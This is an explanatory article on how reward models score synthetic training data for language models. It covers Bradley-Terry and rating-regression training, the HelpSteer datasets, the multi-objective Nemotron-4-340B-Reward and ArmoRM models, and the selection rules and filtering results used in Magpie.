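# Reward models as judges of synthetic training data, and how far their scores measure quality

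## What is a reward model, and why use one to score synthetic data?

A reward model is a neural network that takes an instruction and a response and returns a number meant to predict how well people would rate the response. Developers of language models first used reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning, and now also use them to select training data. A language model writes instructions and responses in bulk, which are called synthetic data. A reward model scores them, and the developers train another model on those that scored well. How well a score measures the quality of synthetic data depends on what the reward model was trained on and on how one defines quality.

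### What the data is for

A language model is first trained on huge amounts of web text, which teaches it to continue documents. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" instead of answering, an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Instruction tuning then trains the model to answer, using a large collection of instructions (also called prompts), each paired with a suitable response. Lambert puts the useful size of this collection at around a million instructions, beyond which returns diminish quickly.

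Instruction tuning uses supervised fine-tuning. The model predicts each response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the dataset's response. The instruction's tokens usually don't count towards the loss, the number that training tries to lower. The model therefore learns to reproduce the responses, including their errors and mannerisms. The procedure doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones, so the choice of training data matters a great deal.

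Preference optimisation trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one instruction, with the one judged better marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. DPO needs no reward model while it runs, but someone or something still has to decide which response is chosen, and developers often use a reward model or another language model for this.

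People used to write most of this material. According to Lambert, that changed with GPT-4-class models, and strong models now write better responses for ordinary instruction data than most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Datasets grew as a result. Stanford's Alpaca dataset (2023) had 52,000 examples and on the order of 10 million training tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 (2025) has more than a million examples and on the order of 10 billion tokens. Synthetic data also contains many bad examples. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), which describes a method for generating instructions, reports that even the strongest models produce some that are ill-defined, unanswerable or useless for training. The data therefore needs to be filtered, and no one can read every row of a dataset this large.

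### Where reward models come from

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used a reward model to train software agents to play Atari games without giving them the score. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, the reward model learned to predict their picks, and the agent then learned to maximise the model's prediction. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the standard method for language models in 2022. According to Lambert, its developers first tuned a model on about 10,000 instructions, then trained a reward model on human comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the language model with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its responses. They used a reward model because reinforcement learning produces far more responses than annotators could grade.

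A reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer added. The language model computes a vector of numbers for each token it processes, and the added layer converts the vector at the last token of the response into a single score. Some reward models return several scores, for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. The meaning of the score depends on the labels used to train the model, and there are two main kinds of labels.

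### Learning from preference pairs

The most common training signal is the preference pair. The formula that links pairs to scores goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking by paired comparison. Write *x* for the instruction, *y_c* for the chosen response, *y_r* for the rejected one, and *r* for the score. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers *y_c* as

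$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

and training minimises the loss

$$L = -\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

averaged over all pairs in the dataset.

Suppose the network gives one response a score of 1.8 and the other 0.6. The formula converts the difference of 1.2 into a probability of 0.77 that people prefer the higher-scored response. The loss is 0.26 if the annotator did prefer that response, and 1.46 if the annotator preferred the other one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores more than three times as strongly. The network learns by repeating this process over many thousands of pairs.

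The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 11.8 and 10.6 would give the same 0.77. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that this makes the zero point arbitrary for each instruction. The loss also does not force scores for different instructions onto a common scale.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about annotators under which the formula holds. Every response has a fixed value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response comes out higher. The differences in bias follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. The first assumption is strong because it treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a single true value, when some of it is surely a difference in taste.

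Sun and colleagues also point out that there is little evidence about any one response. On a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots with the same formula, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In a reward model's training data, a response typically appears in only one comparison. The network therefore can't learn a response's worth from its record of wins and losses. It has to estimate that worth from features of the text, on the assumption that features associated with winning in other comparisons also predict winning in this one. Sun and colleagues defend the approach on the grounds that picking the best response only requires putting the responses in the right order, so a reward model works just as well if its scores are stretched or squeezed versions of the true values.

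### Learning from ratings

The alternative is to collect absolute ratings and train the network to predict them, which is called rating regression. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators rated each response for helpfulness and four other attributes on five-point scales from 0 to 4. The loss is the squared error between the predicted and actual ratings. If annotators gave a response a 3 for helpfulness and the network predicts 2.4, the loss is 0.6² = 0.36. If a second response to the same instruction also got a 3 and the network predicts 3.5, the loss is 0.25. The average loss is then 0.305, which training reduces by moving both predictions towards 3.

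A rating therefore records whether a response was any good, which a comparison does not, but it is also coarser. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare the same responses they had rated. The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the rating gap and the strength of preference. But among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. In the example above, regression makes the two scores more similar, although a preference label might have separated them.

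Wang and colleagues had both kinds of label for the same text, so they could compare training methods fairly. They trained reward models from one 70-billion-parameter base model and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0%, plain Bradley-Terry training 91.5%, and a Bradley-Terry variant that gives more weight to strong preferences 92.7%. Starting that variant from the regression model raised its score to 93.7%. These differences are small compared with the effect of the dataset. In earlier work that they cite, a similar base model scored at most 60% on the benchmark's hard chat questions after training on any of three older datasets, and above 80% after training on HelpSteer2. In all these figures, "quality" means agreement with the benchmark's verdict on which response is better, which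 is based on correctness for maths and coding questions and on something closer to preference for chat questions.

The labels needed cleaning first. Three to five people judged most pairs, and their raw agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped the 10% of tasks where even these differed widely, and dropped the pairs whose average was a tie. Agreement rose to 0.88. This filtering is sensible, but it means the reward model learned from cases on which people more or less agree and has to extrapolate to contested ones.

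### Why use one as a filter

The first reason to use a reward model is speed. It runs once over the finished text, whereas a language model that writes a verdict runs once for every token it writes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes scoring text this way as taking considerably less computation than generating it. In a benchmark on two H100 graphics processors, *Think Twice* (2025) reports a time of 0.015 seconds per response for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a million responses take a little over four hours.

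Human review is also expensive. Lambert puts a single human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, so a million labels would cost at least a million dollars. Human review is uneven too. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of 76% and 73% from two well-known annotation projects. A reward model applies the same criterion to every row, but its mistakes are equally consistent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while machine-made preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. The same reasoning applies to filters, because random errors tend to cancel across a million rows, whereas a systematic preference for, say, a certain tone affects the whole dataset.

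The closest alternative to a reward model is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade a response in words or numbers. *FineInstructions* (2026), a project that turns web documents into instruction data on the scale of pretraining, uses a small LLM judge with a written five-point scale and keeps whatever scores 4 or more. A developer can change a judge's criterion quickly by rewriting the grading instructions, while changing a reward model's criterion generally requires new labels and new training. A judge is slower if it also writes an explanation. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Lambert finds that LLM judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks made for reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from direct comparisons that in some reasoning tasks, models that write a critique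 before they score typically beat score-only models built on the same base.

When an answer can be checked directly, by running a program's tests or comparing a final number, a verifier gives a more reliable result than any of these. But verifiers need problems with an accessible right answer, as Liu and colleagues note. Many chatbot requests, such as those for advice, explanations or a letter to a landlord, have no such answer, though a reward model can still score the responses.

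### Four things that "quality" can mean

Developers speak of filtering for quality, and the word covers at least four properties of a response.

One property of a good response is that people prefer it. Preference pairs record this property, so most reward models learn to predict it. The preference is relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, and that every response in a comparison may be wrong.

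The response that annotators prefer isn't always correct. They work under time pressure and can't check everything, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to do the same.

A response can also be judged by whether it meets the stated constraints. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A language model prompted without the letter rule wrote a pleasant poem about a goldfish, which fails because it breaks that rule. A few lines of code can check rules of this sort without a judgment about which poem is better.

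Finally, a response may have training utility, meaning that training on it improves a model's results on an independent test. This also depends on what the model can already do and how the developers use the response. Lambert describes two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers built preference pairs by taking the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. The idea is that a model learns more from the contrast between the two responses than from the quality of either one. If so, a poor response can be valuable data when it is used as the rejected one.

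An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. Suppose the instruction is "In one sentence and without digits, tell a child how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth," and the response is "Sunlight is such a fast runner that it leaves the Sun and lands on your nose just eight seconds later!" Plenty of people would like this better than a flat "About eight minutes." It is one sentence with no digits, as instructed, but it is wrong, because the trip takes a little over eight minutes. Supervised fine-tuning on this response would teach a model a falsehood. The response would be useful as the rejected half of a preference pair if the preferred half were the same sentence with "minutes" in place of "seconds", because the two would differ only in the error. The corrected sentence is likeable, true and within the rules, yet a model that already gets such questions right would learn almost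 nothing from it. A reward model that had learned mostly from tone would score the two versions almost alike.

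## How does a multi-objective reward model turn a response into a score?

A multi-objective reward model gives each response several scores, for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a formula combines them into one number. The idea is that a reward model that scores tone as if it were correctness might do better if it had to predict the two separately. Two well-documented examples, both from 2024, are Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by NVIDIA, and ArmoRM, by a group of university researchers.

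### The ratings

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, asked people to rate each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. They did this because a preference pair records which response won but not why, so a network trained on pairs can learn the wrong reason, such as length. Helpfulness is the overall rating. Correctness covers missing facts as well as wrong ones, and coherence covers consistency and clarity. Complexity is the expertise needed to write the response, and verbosity is the amount of detail. A high score for complexity or verbosity doesn't mean the response is better, because these two attributes only describe it.

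The HelpSteer dataset has 37,120 rated responses. A 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, and about 200 annotators in the United States rated them, with one annotator per response. When each prompt has many responses, rating them takes less work than comparing them in pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses.

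*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor dataset, which has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. At least three of about 1,000 annotators rated each response, and they rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. The annotators weren't programmers, so the researchers removed prompts containing code. The correctness ratings therefore give no direct evidence about programs.

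An example from the annotation guidelines shows that a response can score high on some attributes and low on others. The prompt quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks for a yes or no answer on whether it contains any religious comments. The response "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and a 0 for complexity and verbosity. "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets the same scores for correctness and coherence, but a 3 for helpfulness, a 1 for complexity and a 2 for verbosity.

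At first the annotators didn't agree much, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 for helpfulness. The researchers clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings of each response, which raised kappa to 0.71. Dropping the prompts on which annotators still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.79. In total, the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations. Only part of the improvement is real, because discarding ratings that disagree raises kappa by itself.

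| Attribute | Agreement in HelpSteer2 (kappa) | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Annotators agreed well on only two of the five attributes, helpfulness and correctness, and those two measure nearly the same thing. In the first dataset, Wang and colleagues found that the four specific attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, based on its unrounded correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so the other three add almost nothing. People may find a response helpful mainly when it is correct, or people who like a response may also tend to mark it as correct. The correlation doesn't show which explanation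 is right, and that matters to anyone using the correctness score to check facts.

### Five numbers from one token

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is built on a language model with 340 billion parameters. The vector this model computes for each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the vector at the end of the response can reflect the entire prompt and response. That vector contains 18,432 numbers.

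Normally a final layer converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the developers describe replacing that layer with a linear one that has five outputs. If *h* is the vector, the prediction for attribute *k* is

$$\hat r_k = \sum_{j=1}^{18432} w_{kj}\, h_j$$

Each attribute has its own list of 18,432 weights, and all five predictions come from the same vector in one pass. Training on HelpSteer2 reduces the squared error between the predictions and the human ratings.

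To get a single score, NVIDIA recommends this weighted sum on the page that accompanies the model:

$$s = 0.30\,r_{help} + 0.74\,r_{corr} + 0.46\,r_{coh} + 0.47\,r_{compl} - 0.33\,r_{verb}$$

With the guideline ratings for the pop song question, "No" gets 1.20 + 2.96 + 1.84 = 6.00. The full sentence gets 0.90 + 2.96 + 1.84 + 0.47 − 0.66 = 5.51. The shorter answer scores higher, which matches the annotators' helpfulness ratings.

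Wang, Dong and colleagues didn't get the weights from annotators but searched for the combination that gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench, the same benchmark on which they then reported the result of 92.0%. Accuracy isn't very sensitive to the exact values. Searching only over whole-number weights lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and using the helpfulness prediction alone lowers it by 1.0. For a smaller, 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings, the search gave weights of 0.65, 0.80, 0.45, 0.55 and −0.40. When Wang and colleagues used this model to choose preference pairs for training, they kept the first three weights and dropped those for complexity and verbosity, so the same reward model can have different overall scores for different uses.

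### ArmoRM, step by step

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, considered fixed weights too rigid, because safety should count for a lot when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous response but hardly matters when it asks for help with a maths problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), therefore computes new weights for every prompt.

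ArmoRM is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 network from an earlier pairwise reward model, which several of ArmoRM's researchers had helped develop. They froze this network, so training ArmoRM didn't change it. For a prompt *x* and response *y*, the network produces a vector *h(x, y)* of 4,096 numbers at the last token.

A linear layer *W* then predicts 19 attributes from the vector:

$$r = W^{\top} h(x,y), \qquad \text{with } W \text{ chosen to minimise } \lVert W^{\top}h(x,y) - r_{true} \rVert^2$$

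averaged over the training examples. Since the base doesn't change, this is ordinary linear regression, and it ran on a CPU. The ratings come from eight datasets. HelpSteer supplies its five attributes. UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 rated, supplies another five, such as truthfulness and instruction following. Five more concern code, one records whether a response is safe, and three are general quality scores. The researchers rescaled all ratings to lie between 0 and 1. No response has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. They kept HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness as separate attributes although the two are similar, because people judged one and GPT-4 judged the other.

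Most of the 19 predictions rise with predicted verbosity, and any average of them with positive weights would too. To prevent this, ArmoRM subtracts some of the verbosity score from each attribute:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{verb}$$

The researchers chose each λ so that, across the responses in UltraFeedback, the adjusted attribute has a rank correlation of zero with predicted verbosity.

The weights come from a small network called the gating network. Its input is *h(x)*, the vector at the last token of the prompt, which the base computes anyway on its way to the response. Three hidden layers of 1,024 units lead to 19 outputs, which a softmax function turns into positive weights *g(x)* that add up to 1. The final score is

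$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

ArmoRM learns to score attributes from ratings, but its gating network learns their weights from preference pairs in ten datasets, with everything else frozen. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the scores multiplied by a learned factor β that starts at 100. ArmoRM needs this factor because its scores lie so close together. *reward-lens* (2026), a study of the inner workings of reward models, found an average gap between two responses of only 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the type of pair. A gap of 0.03 would give a preference probability of 0.51 without the factor, and 0.95 with β at 100.

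The verbosity correction has a side effect on the weights. Writing out the sum gives

$$R = \sum_i g_i r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big) r_{verb}$$

so although the gating network produces only positive weights, the total weight on verbosity can be negative.

The correction is also weaker than "zero correlation" suggests. It holds on average over one dataset, and it concerns the network's own estimate of verbosity, which isn't the same as length. Each λ is the same for every prompt, so a response that needed to be detailed gets the same penalty as one that rambles. Even if each adjusted attribute has zero rank correlation with verbosity, their weighted sum may not. A preference for long responses could therefore easily survive in particular kinds of prompt.

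### A worked example

The model card for ArmoRM, which the RLHFlow project released, includes an example from HelpSteer's validation set. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is "Nicely, Beautifully, Handsome, Stunning, Wonderful, Gorgeous, Pretty, Stunning, Elegant".

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM's prediction | 2.78 | 2.86 | 3.48 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
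| Human rating | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

ArmoRM's raw outputs range from 0 to 1. The table shows them converted to HelpSteer's scale by multiplying by 5 and subtracting 0.5, so a raw helpfulness of 0.656 becomes 2.78. All five predictions are lower than the human ratings, by between 0.14 (correctness) and 0.70 (verbosity), but the general pattern across attributes is similar. The response lists "Stunning" twice and includes two adverbs. The human annotator gave it full marks for coherence despite these flaws, so the network's lower score isn't obviously the worse judgement.

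For this prompt, the three largest weights in magnitude after the verbosity correction are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for HelpSteer's verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following. The model multiplies each of the 19 attributes' raw predictions by its weight and adds the products to get the score. For example, HelpSteer's verbosity has a raw prediction of 0.359, so it contributes −0.109 × 0.359 = −0.039.

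If the predicted verbosity were one point higher on the 0 to 4 scale, the raw value would rise by 0.2 and the score would fall by about 0.022, other things being equal. That drop is about as large as the smallest of the average gaps in *reward-lens*, so one point of verbosity could determine which of two similar responses scores higher.

### What one number hides

In a weighted sum, a strength can make up for a weakness. For example, suppose a developer uses the formula for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to compare two responses. One is plainly worded and mostly correct, with a 3 for correctness and a 1 for complexity. The other mixes true and false information, which the guidelines rate as a 2 for correctness, but reads as if a university student of the subject had written it, which is a 3 for complexity. Its lower correctness lowers its total by 0.74 points and its higher complexity raises it by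 0.94, so the less accurate response scores 0.20 higher. If its helpfulness is also a point lower, its total drops by another 0.30, and it scores only 0.10 below the more accurate one. The developer can avoid this by requiring a minimum correctness score, but only if they have kept the separate scores.

The positive weight on complexity is odd. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected annotators' written reasons for their preferences and had a language model sort them by topic. About 61% of the reasons discussed correctness and only 8% discussed complexity, yet complexity has a larger weight in the Nemotron formula than helpfulness does. The weights were chosen to separate better from worse responses in one benchmark, so they need not match people's reasons. Complex responses may also tend to be verbose, in which case the positive weight on complexity and the negative weight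 on verbosity partly cancel.

The individual weights are hard to interpret because the attributes are correlated. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other barely changes the ranking. This probably explains why correctness has 2.5 times the weight of helpfulness in the 340-billion-parameter model but only 1.2 times in the 70-billion-parameter model, although both were trained on the same ratings. The difference doesn't show that the larger model's scores depend more on factual accuracy.

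### How interpretable are the separate scores?

Wang, Xiong and colleagues say they designed ArmoRM mainly to be interpretable. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it shows how much each objective contributes to a score. In their example, a score owes 40% to helpfulness and 60% to length. Someone who saw this would notice the bias toward length and could set that weight to zero.

Rating regression also gives the individual scores a meaning. A helpfulness score of 3 is defined in writing as mostly helpful with some room for improvement. Pairwise training provides no such definitions. The best pairwise model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave the benchmark's responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one of its pair, which someone could hardly guess from the number alone.

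These advantages are real, but ArmoRM's example shows their limits. The largest weight went to code complexity, although the request was for synonyms and had nothing to do with programming. The gating network was trained only to predict preferences, and nothing in that training penalises weighting an irrelevant attribute if doing so improves the predictions. The ratings for code complexity came from a dataset about code, so it is unclear what that output measures in a list of adjectives. The breakdown accurately shows how the score was calculated, but it makes little sense as an explanation of why the response is good or bad.

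The attribute names can also mislead. "Correctness" predicts the rating an annotator would give for correctness, and the network computes it in a single pass without looking anything up. ArmoRM's "truthfulness" predicts the rating GPT-4 would give. A reader can't tell from a correctness score of 2.9 which statement is wrong, or whether the network reacted to the facts or to the style. The paper's experiments measure only how often ArmoRM picks the right response on RewardBench. They don't test whether each attribute responds to the property it is named after, or whether people can use the breakdown to catch mistakes.

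*reward-lens* tracked how the score gap between two responses develops from layer to layer in ArmoRM and in Skywork, a single-score reward model of the same size and depth. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, whatever the type of pair. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier, at depths that varied widely from pair to pair. The paper attributes this difference to ArmoRM's multi-objective design. That may be right, but the paper compares only two models, and ArmoRM's frozen base came from single-score training, so the difference could come from the base networks.

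### Ratings against comparisons

The developers of the HelpSteer models also expected ratings to make reward models more accurate. Ratings show how far apart two responses are, while a preference shows only which one is better. Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out that converting ratings into preference pairs gives responses rated 1 and 5 the same label as responses rated 2 and 3. NVIDIA also found that predicting several attributes helped to separate helpfulness from length.

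The matched comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, in which the best regression model and the best purely pairwise model finished 0.3 points apart on RewardBench, supports the point about distance. Its annotators recorded the strength of each preference as *m*, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. Writing Δ for the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and σ for the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, Wang and colleagues tried three losses:

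$$L_{plain} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{margin} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{scaled} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The plain loss does not use the strength of a preference. The margin loss requires a larger gap between the two scores when the preference is stronger, and the scaled loss gives stronger preferences more weight. Suppose annotators found one response much better than the other and the network scores it higher by 1. The plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13, so the margin loss penalizes the network heavily even though its ranking is correct. On the benchmark, the margin loss did no better than the plain loss, and only the scaled loss came close to regression on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the training uses all the information in them.

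The same experiment gives less support to the extra attributes. A model that learned all five scored 92.4%, below the 93.0% for helpfulness alone, even though the researchers had searched for its combining weights on the benchmark itself. This doesn't refute NVIDIA's claim about length, because overall accuracy doesn't test that claim directly. But since the extra attributes didn't improve accuracy here, the result suggests that the main reason to keep them separate is what developers can do with them.

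Combining the two kinds of label worked best when pairwise training followed regression. The reverse order scored 92.2%, which is worse than regression alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that a pairwise model's scores, which can be as low as −35, make a poor starting point for predicting ratings between 0 and 4. The second stage also needed new comparisons. When they converted the old ratings into pairs instead, the model scored 92.9%, no better than after the first stage. All these figures come from one base model, and for each method the researchers reported whichever of a few saved versions did best on the benchmark, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

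ArmoRM's gains look larger. It scored 89.0 on a version of RewardBench that includes some older test sets, against 83.6 for the pairwise model it was built on. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%, and from reasoning, where it rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. But ArmoRM's additional training used eight sets of ratings and ten of preferences, so the two models weren't compared on equal data. The paper also doesn't report results with fixed weights or without the verbosity correction, so it's impossible to tell how much the gating network contributed.

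The choice of base model may matter more than any of this. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models with up to about 10 billion parameters. They used pairwise training on HelpSteer2-Preference and five-attribute regression on HelpSteer2. For the regression models, they chose the weights that combine the attribute scores on separate validation pairs, which avoids tuning on the benchmark. Replacing the usual Llama 3 base with the best alternative of similar size improved benchmark results by 3% to 14%.

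## How are the scores used to choose responses for a dataset?

A reward model only scores responses, so developers also need a rule for deciding which ones to keep. Five rules are common, alone or in combination, and different rules can produce quite different datasets from the same scores.

### The selection rules

Suppose a chat model has written three responses to each of four instructions, and a reward model has scored them. The base model that the developers plan to train has also answered each instruction once. The table shows invented scores. Negative scores are normal for pairwise reward models because their zero point is arbitrary.

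| Instruction | Category | Scores of the three responses | Score of the base model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation | Maths | −3, −5, −9 | −8 |
| Prove an inequality | Maths | −6, −7, −13 | −6.5 |
| Plan a birthday party | Other | 2, 1, −1 | 3 |
| Write a limerick | Other | −2, −3, −10 | −4 |

With an absolute threshold, developers keep every response that scores above a fixed value. A threshold of −4 keeps one solution to the equation, two limericks and all three party plans, but no proof of the inequality. *FineInstructions* applies this rule to the ratings of an LLM judge, and reports that the filter also removes malformed instructions and answers with no basis in the source document.

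Developers can instead keep a top percentage of the responses in each task category. Keeping the top third selects two solutions to the equation from the six maths responses and two party plans from the other six. This stops easy categories from crowding out maths, but the inequality still has no response, and now the limerick has none either.

Both rules are forms of pooled selection, which compares scores across instructions even though pairwise training doesn't put those scores on a common scale. Best-of-n selection only requires scores to rank responses to the same instruction. Developers sample n responses to each instruction and keep the one with the highest score. Here, they would keep the responses that scored −3, −6, 2 and −2. They keep one response for every instruction, even if all of its responses are bad. Sampling more responses brings diminishing returns. If the scores for one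 instruction follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 about 2.0.

To build a preference pair, developers often take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. For the equation, this gives a pair with scores of −3 and −9, and the middle response goes unused. The wide gap makes it less likely that the reward model has misranked the two.

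The last rule uses the margin over the base model's response to the same instruction. Keeping only responses with a margin above zero leaves two solutions to the equation, one proof, two limericks and no party plans. The party plans have high scores, but the base model's own plan scores even higher. If the reward model adds some arbitrary amount *c(x)* to every score for instruction *x*, the margin removes it:

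$$\big(r(x,y)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_{base})+c(x)\big)=r(x,y)-r(x,y_{base})$$

The margin also roughly indicates how useful a response is for training, because a model probably has little to learn from a response no better than its own. But the margin depends on a single response from the base model, which may be unusually good or bad.

### Magpie

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, generated millions of instructions and responses and used several of these rules to select from them. Conversations with a chat model follow a fixed format, in which a marker opens the user's turn, the instruction follows, and further markers close that turn and open the assistant's. Xu and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and it generated an instruction because that is what usually comes next. They then gave it that instruction in the normal format and recorded its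 response.

It's a little surprising that this works, because instruction tuning doesn't usually train a model to write instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest that models memorise the distribution of instructions anyway, but they leave the question open.

Magpie ran its method on two versions of Llama 3. The 8-billion-parameter version produced 3 million rows, called Magpie-Air, and the 70-billion-parameter version produced 1 million, called Magpie-Pro. Magpie sampled the instructions with a lot of randomness for variety, but always chose the most probable next token for the responses. Air cost about $0.12 per thousand rows, and Pro about $1.10.

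The 8-billion-parameter Llama then rated every instruction for quality, from very poor to excellent, and for difficulty, from very easy to very hard. Xu and colleagues used a separate model to measure how similar each instruction was to its nearest neighbour, so that they could remove duplicates. They scored the responses with FsfairX, a pairwise reward model built on Llama 3. They also computed the difference between each response's score and the score of the Llama 3 base model's response, which they obtained by prompting the base model with worked examples.

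One criterion requires a score above −12 and the other a margin above 0, thresholds that were set by experiment. The stated purpose of the score criterion is to remove bad responses, such as refusals and repetitive text, so a score above −12 doesn't imply that a response is excellent. The margin criterion isn't very demanding either, because a chat model's response only has to score higher than one from a model without instruction tuning. Most of the filters then keep the remaining rows with the longest responses, usually 300,000 of them.

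### What the Magpie filters achieved

To test the filters, Xu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on each version of the data. They used two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares the trained model's responses with those of a stronger model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and produces both a plain win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long responses. Arena-Hard's 500 requests are more difficult. "Quality" here therefore means training utility, as measured by an LLM judge's preferences.

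The table gives the results for Magpie-Pro. Every filter also removes duplicate instructions.

| Data | Instruction quality | Difficulty | Reward criterion | Keeps the longest | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, plain (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 300,000 rows | – | – | – | – | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.9 |
| Main filter | Average or better | Any | Score > −12 | 300,000 | 25.08 | 29.47 | 18.9 |
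| Filter 2 | Good or better | Easy or harder | Score > −12 | 300,000 | 25.15 | 26.50 | 18.9 |
| Filter 3 | Any | Any | Score > −12 | 300,000 | 23.90 | 25.21 | 18.3 |
| Filter 4 | Good or better | Easy or harder | Margin > 0 | 300,000 | 24.20 | 25.33 | 17.9 |
| Filter 5 | Good or better | Easy or harder | Score > −12 | No (338,000 rows) | 24.85 | 25.12 | 18.4 |
| Filter 6 | Any | Half easy, half harder | Score > −12 | 200,000 | 23.20 | 28.43 | 17.9 |

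The main filter raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.65% to 25.08%, slightly above the 24.16% from training on the full million unfiltered rows. For Magpie-Air, the filter was stricter about difficulty and used the margin instead of the score. It raised the length-controlled win rate only from 21.99% to 22.66%, and Arena-Hard fell from 15.8% to 14.9%. Neither change means much, because Xu and colleagues list a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for the AlpacaEval results, and an Arena-Hard win rate of 15% on 500 requests has a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

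No filter gave the best result in every comparison. Filter 2 had the highest length-controlled win rate, and the main filter had the highest plain win rate. When Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the opponent in AlpacaEval, Filter 4 had the highest length-controlled win rate and Filter 6 the highest plain win rate.

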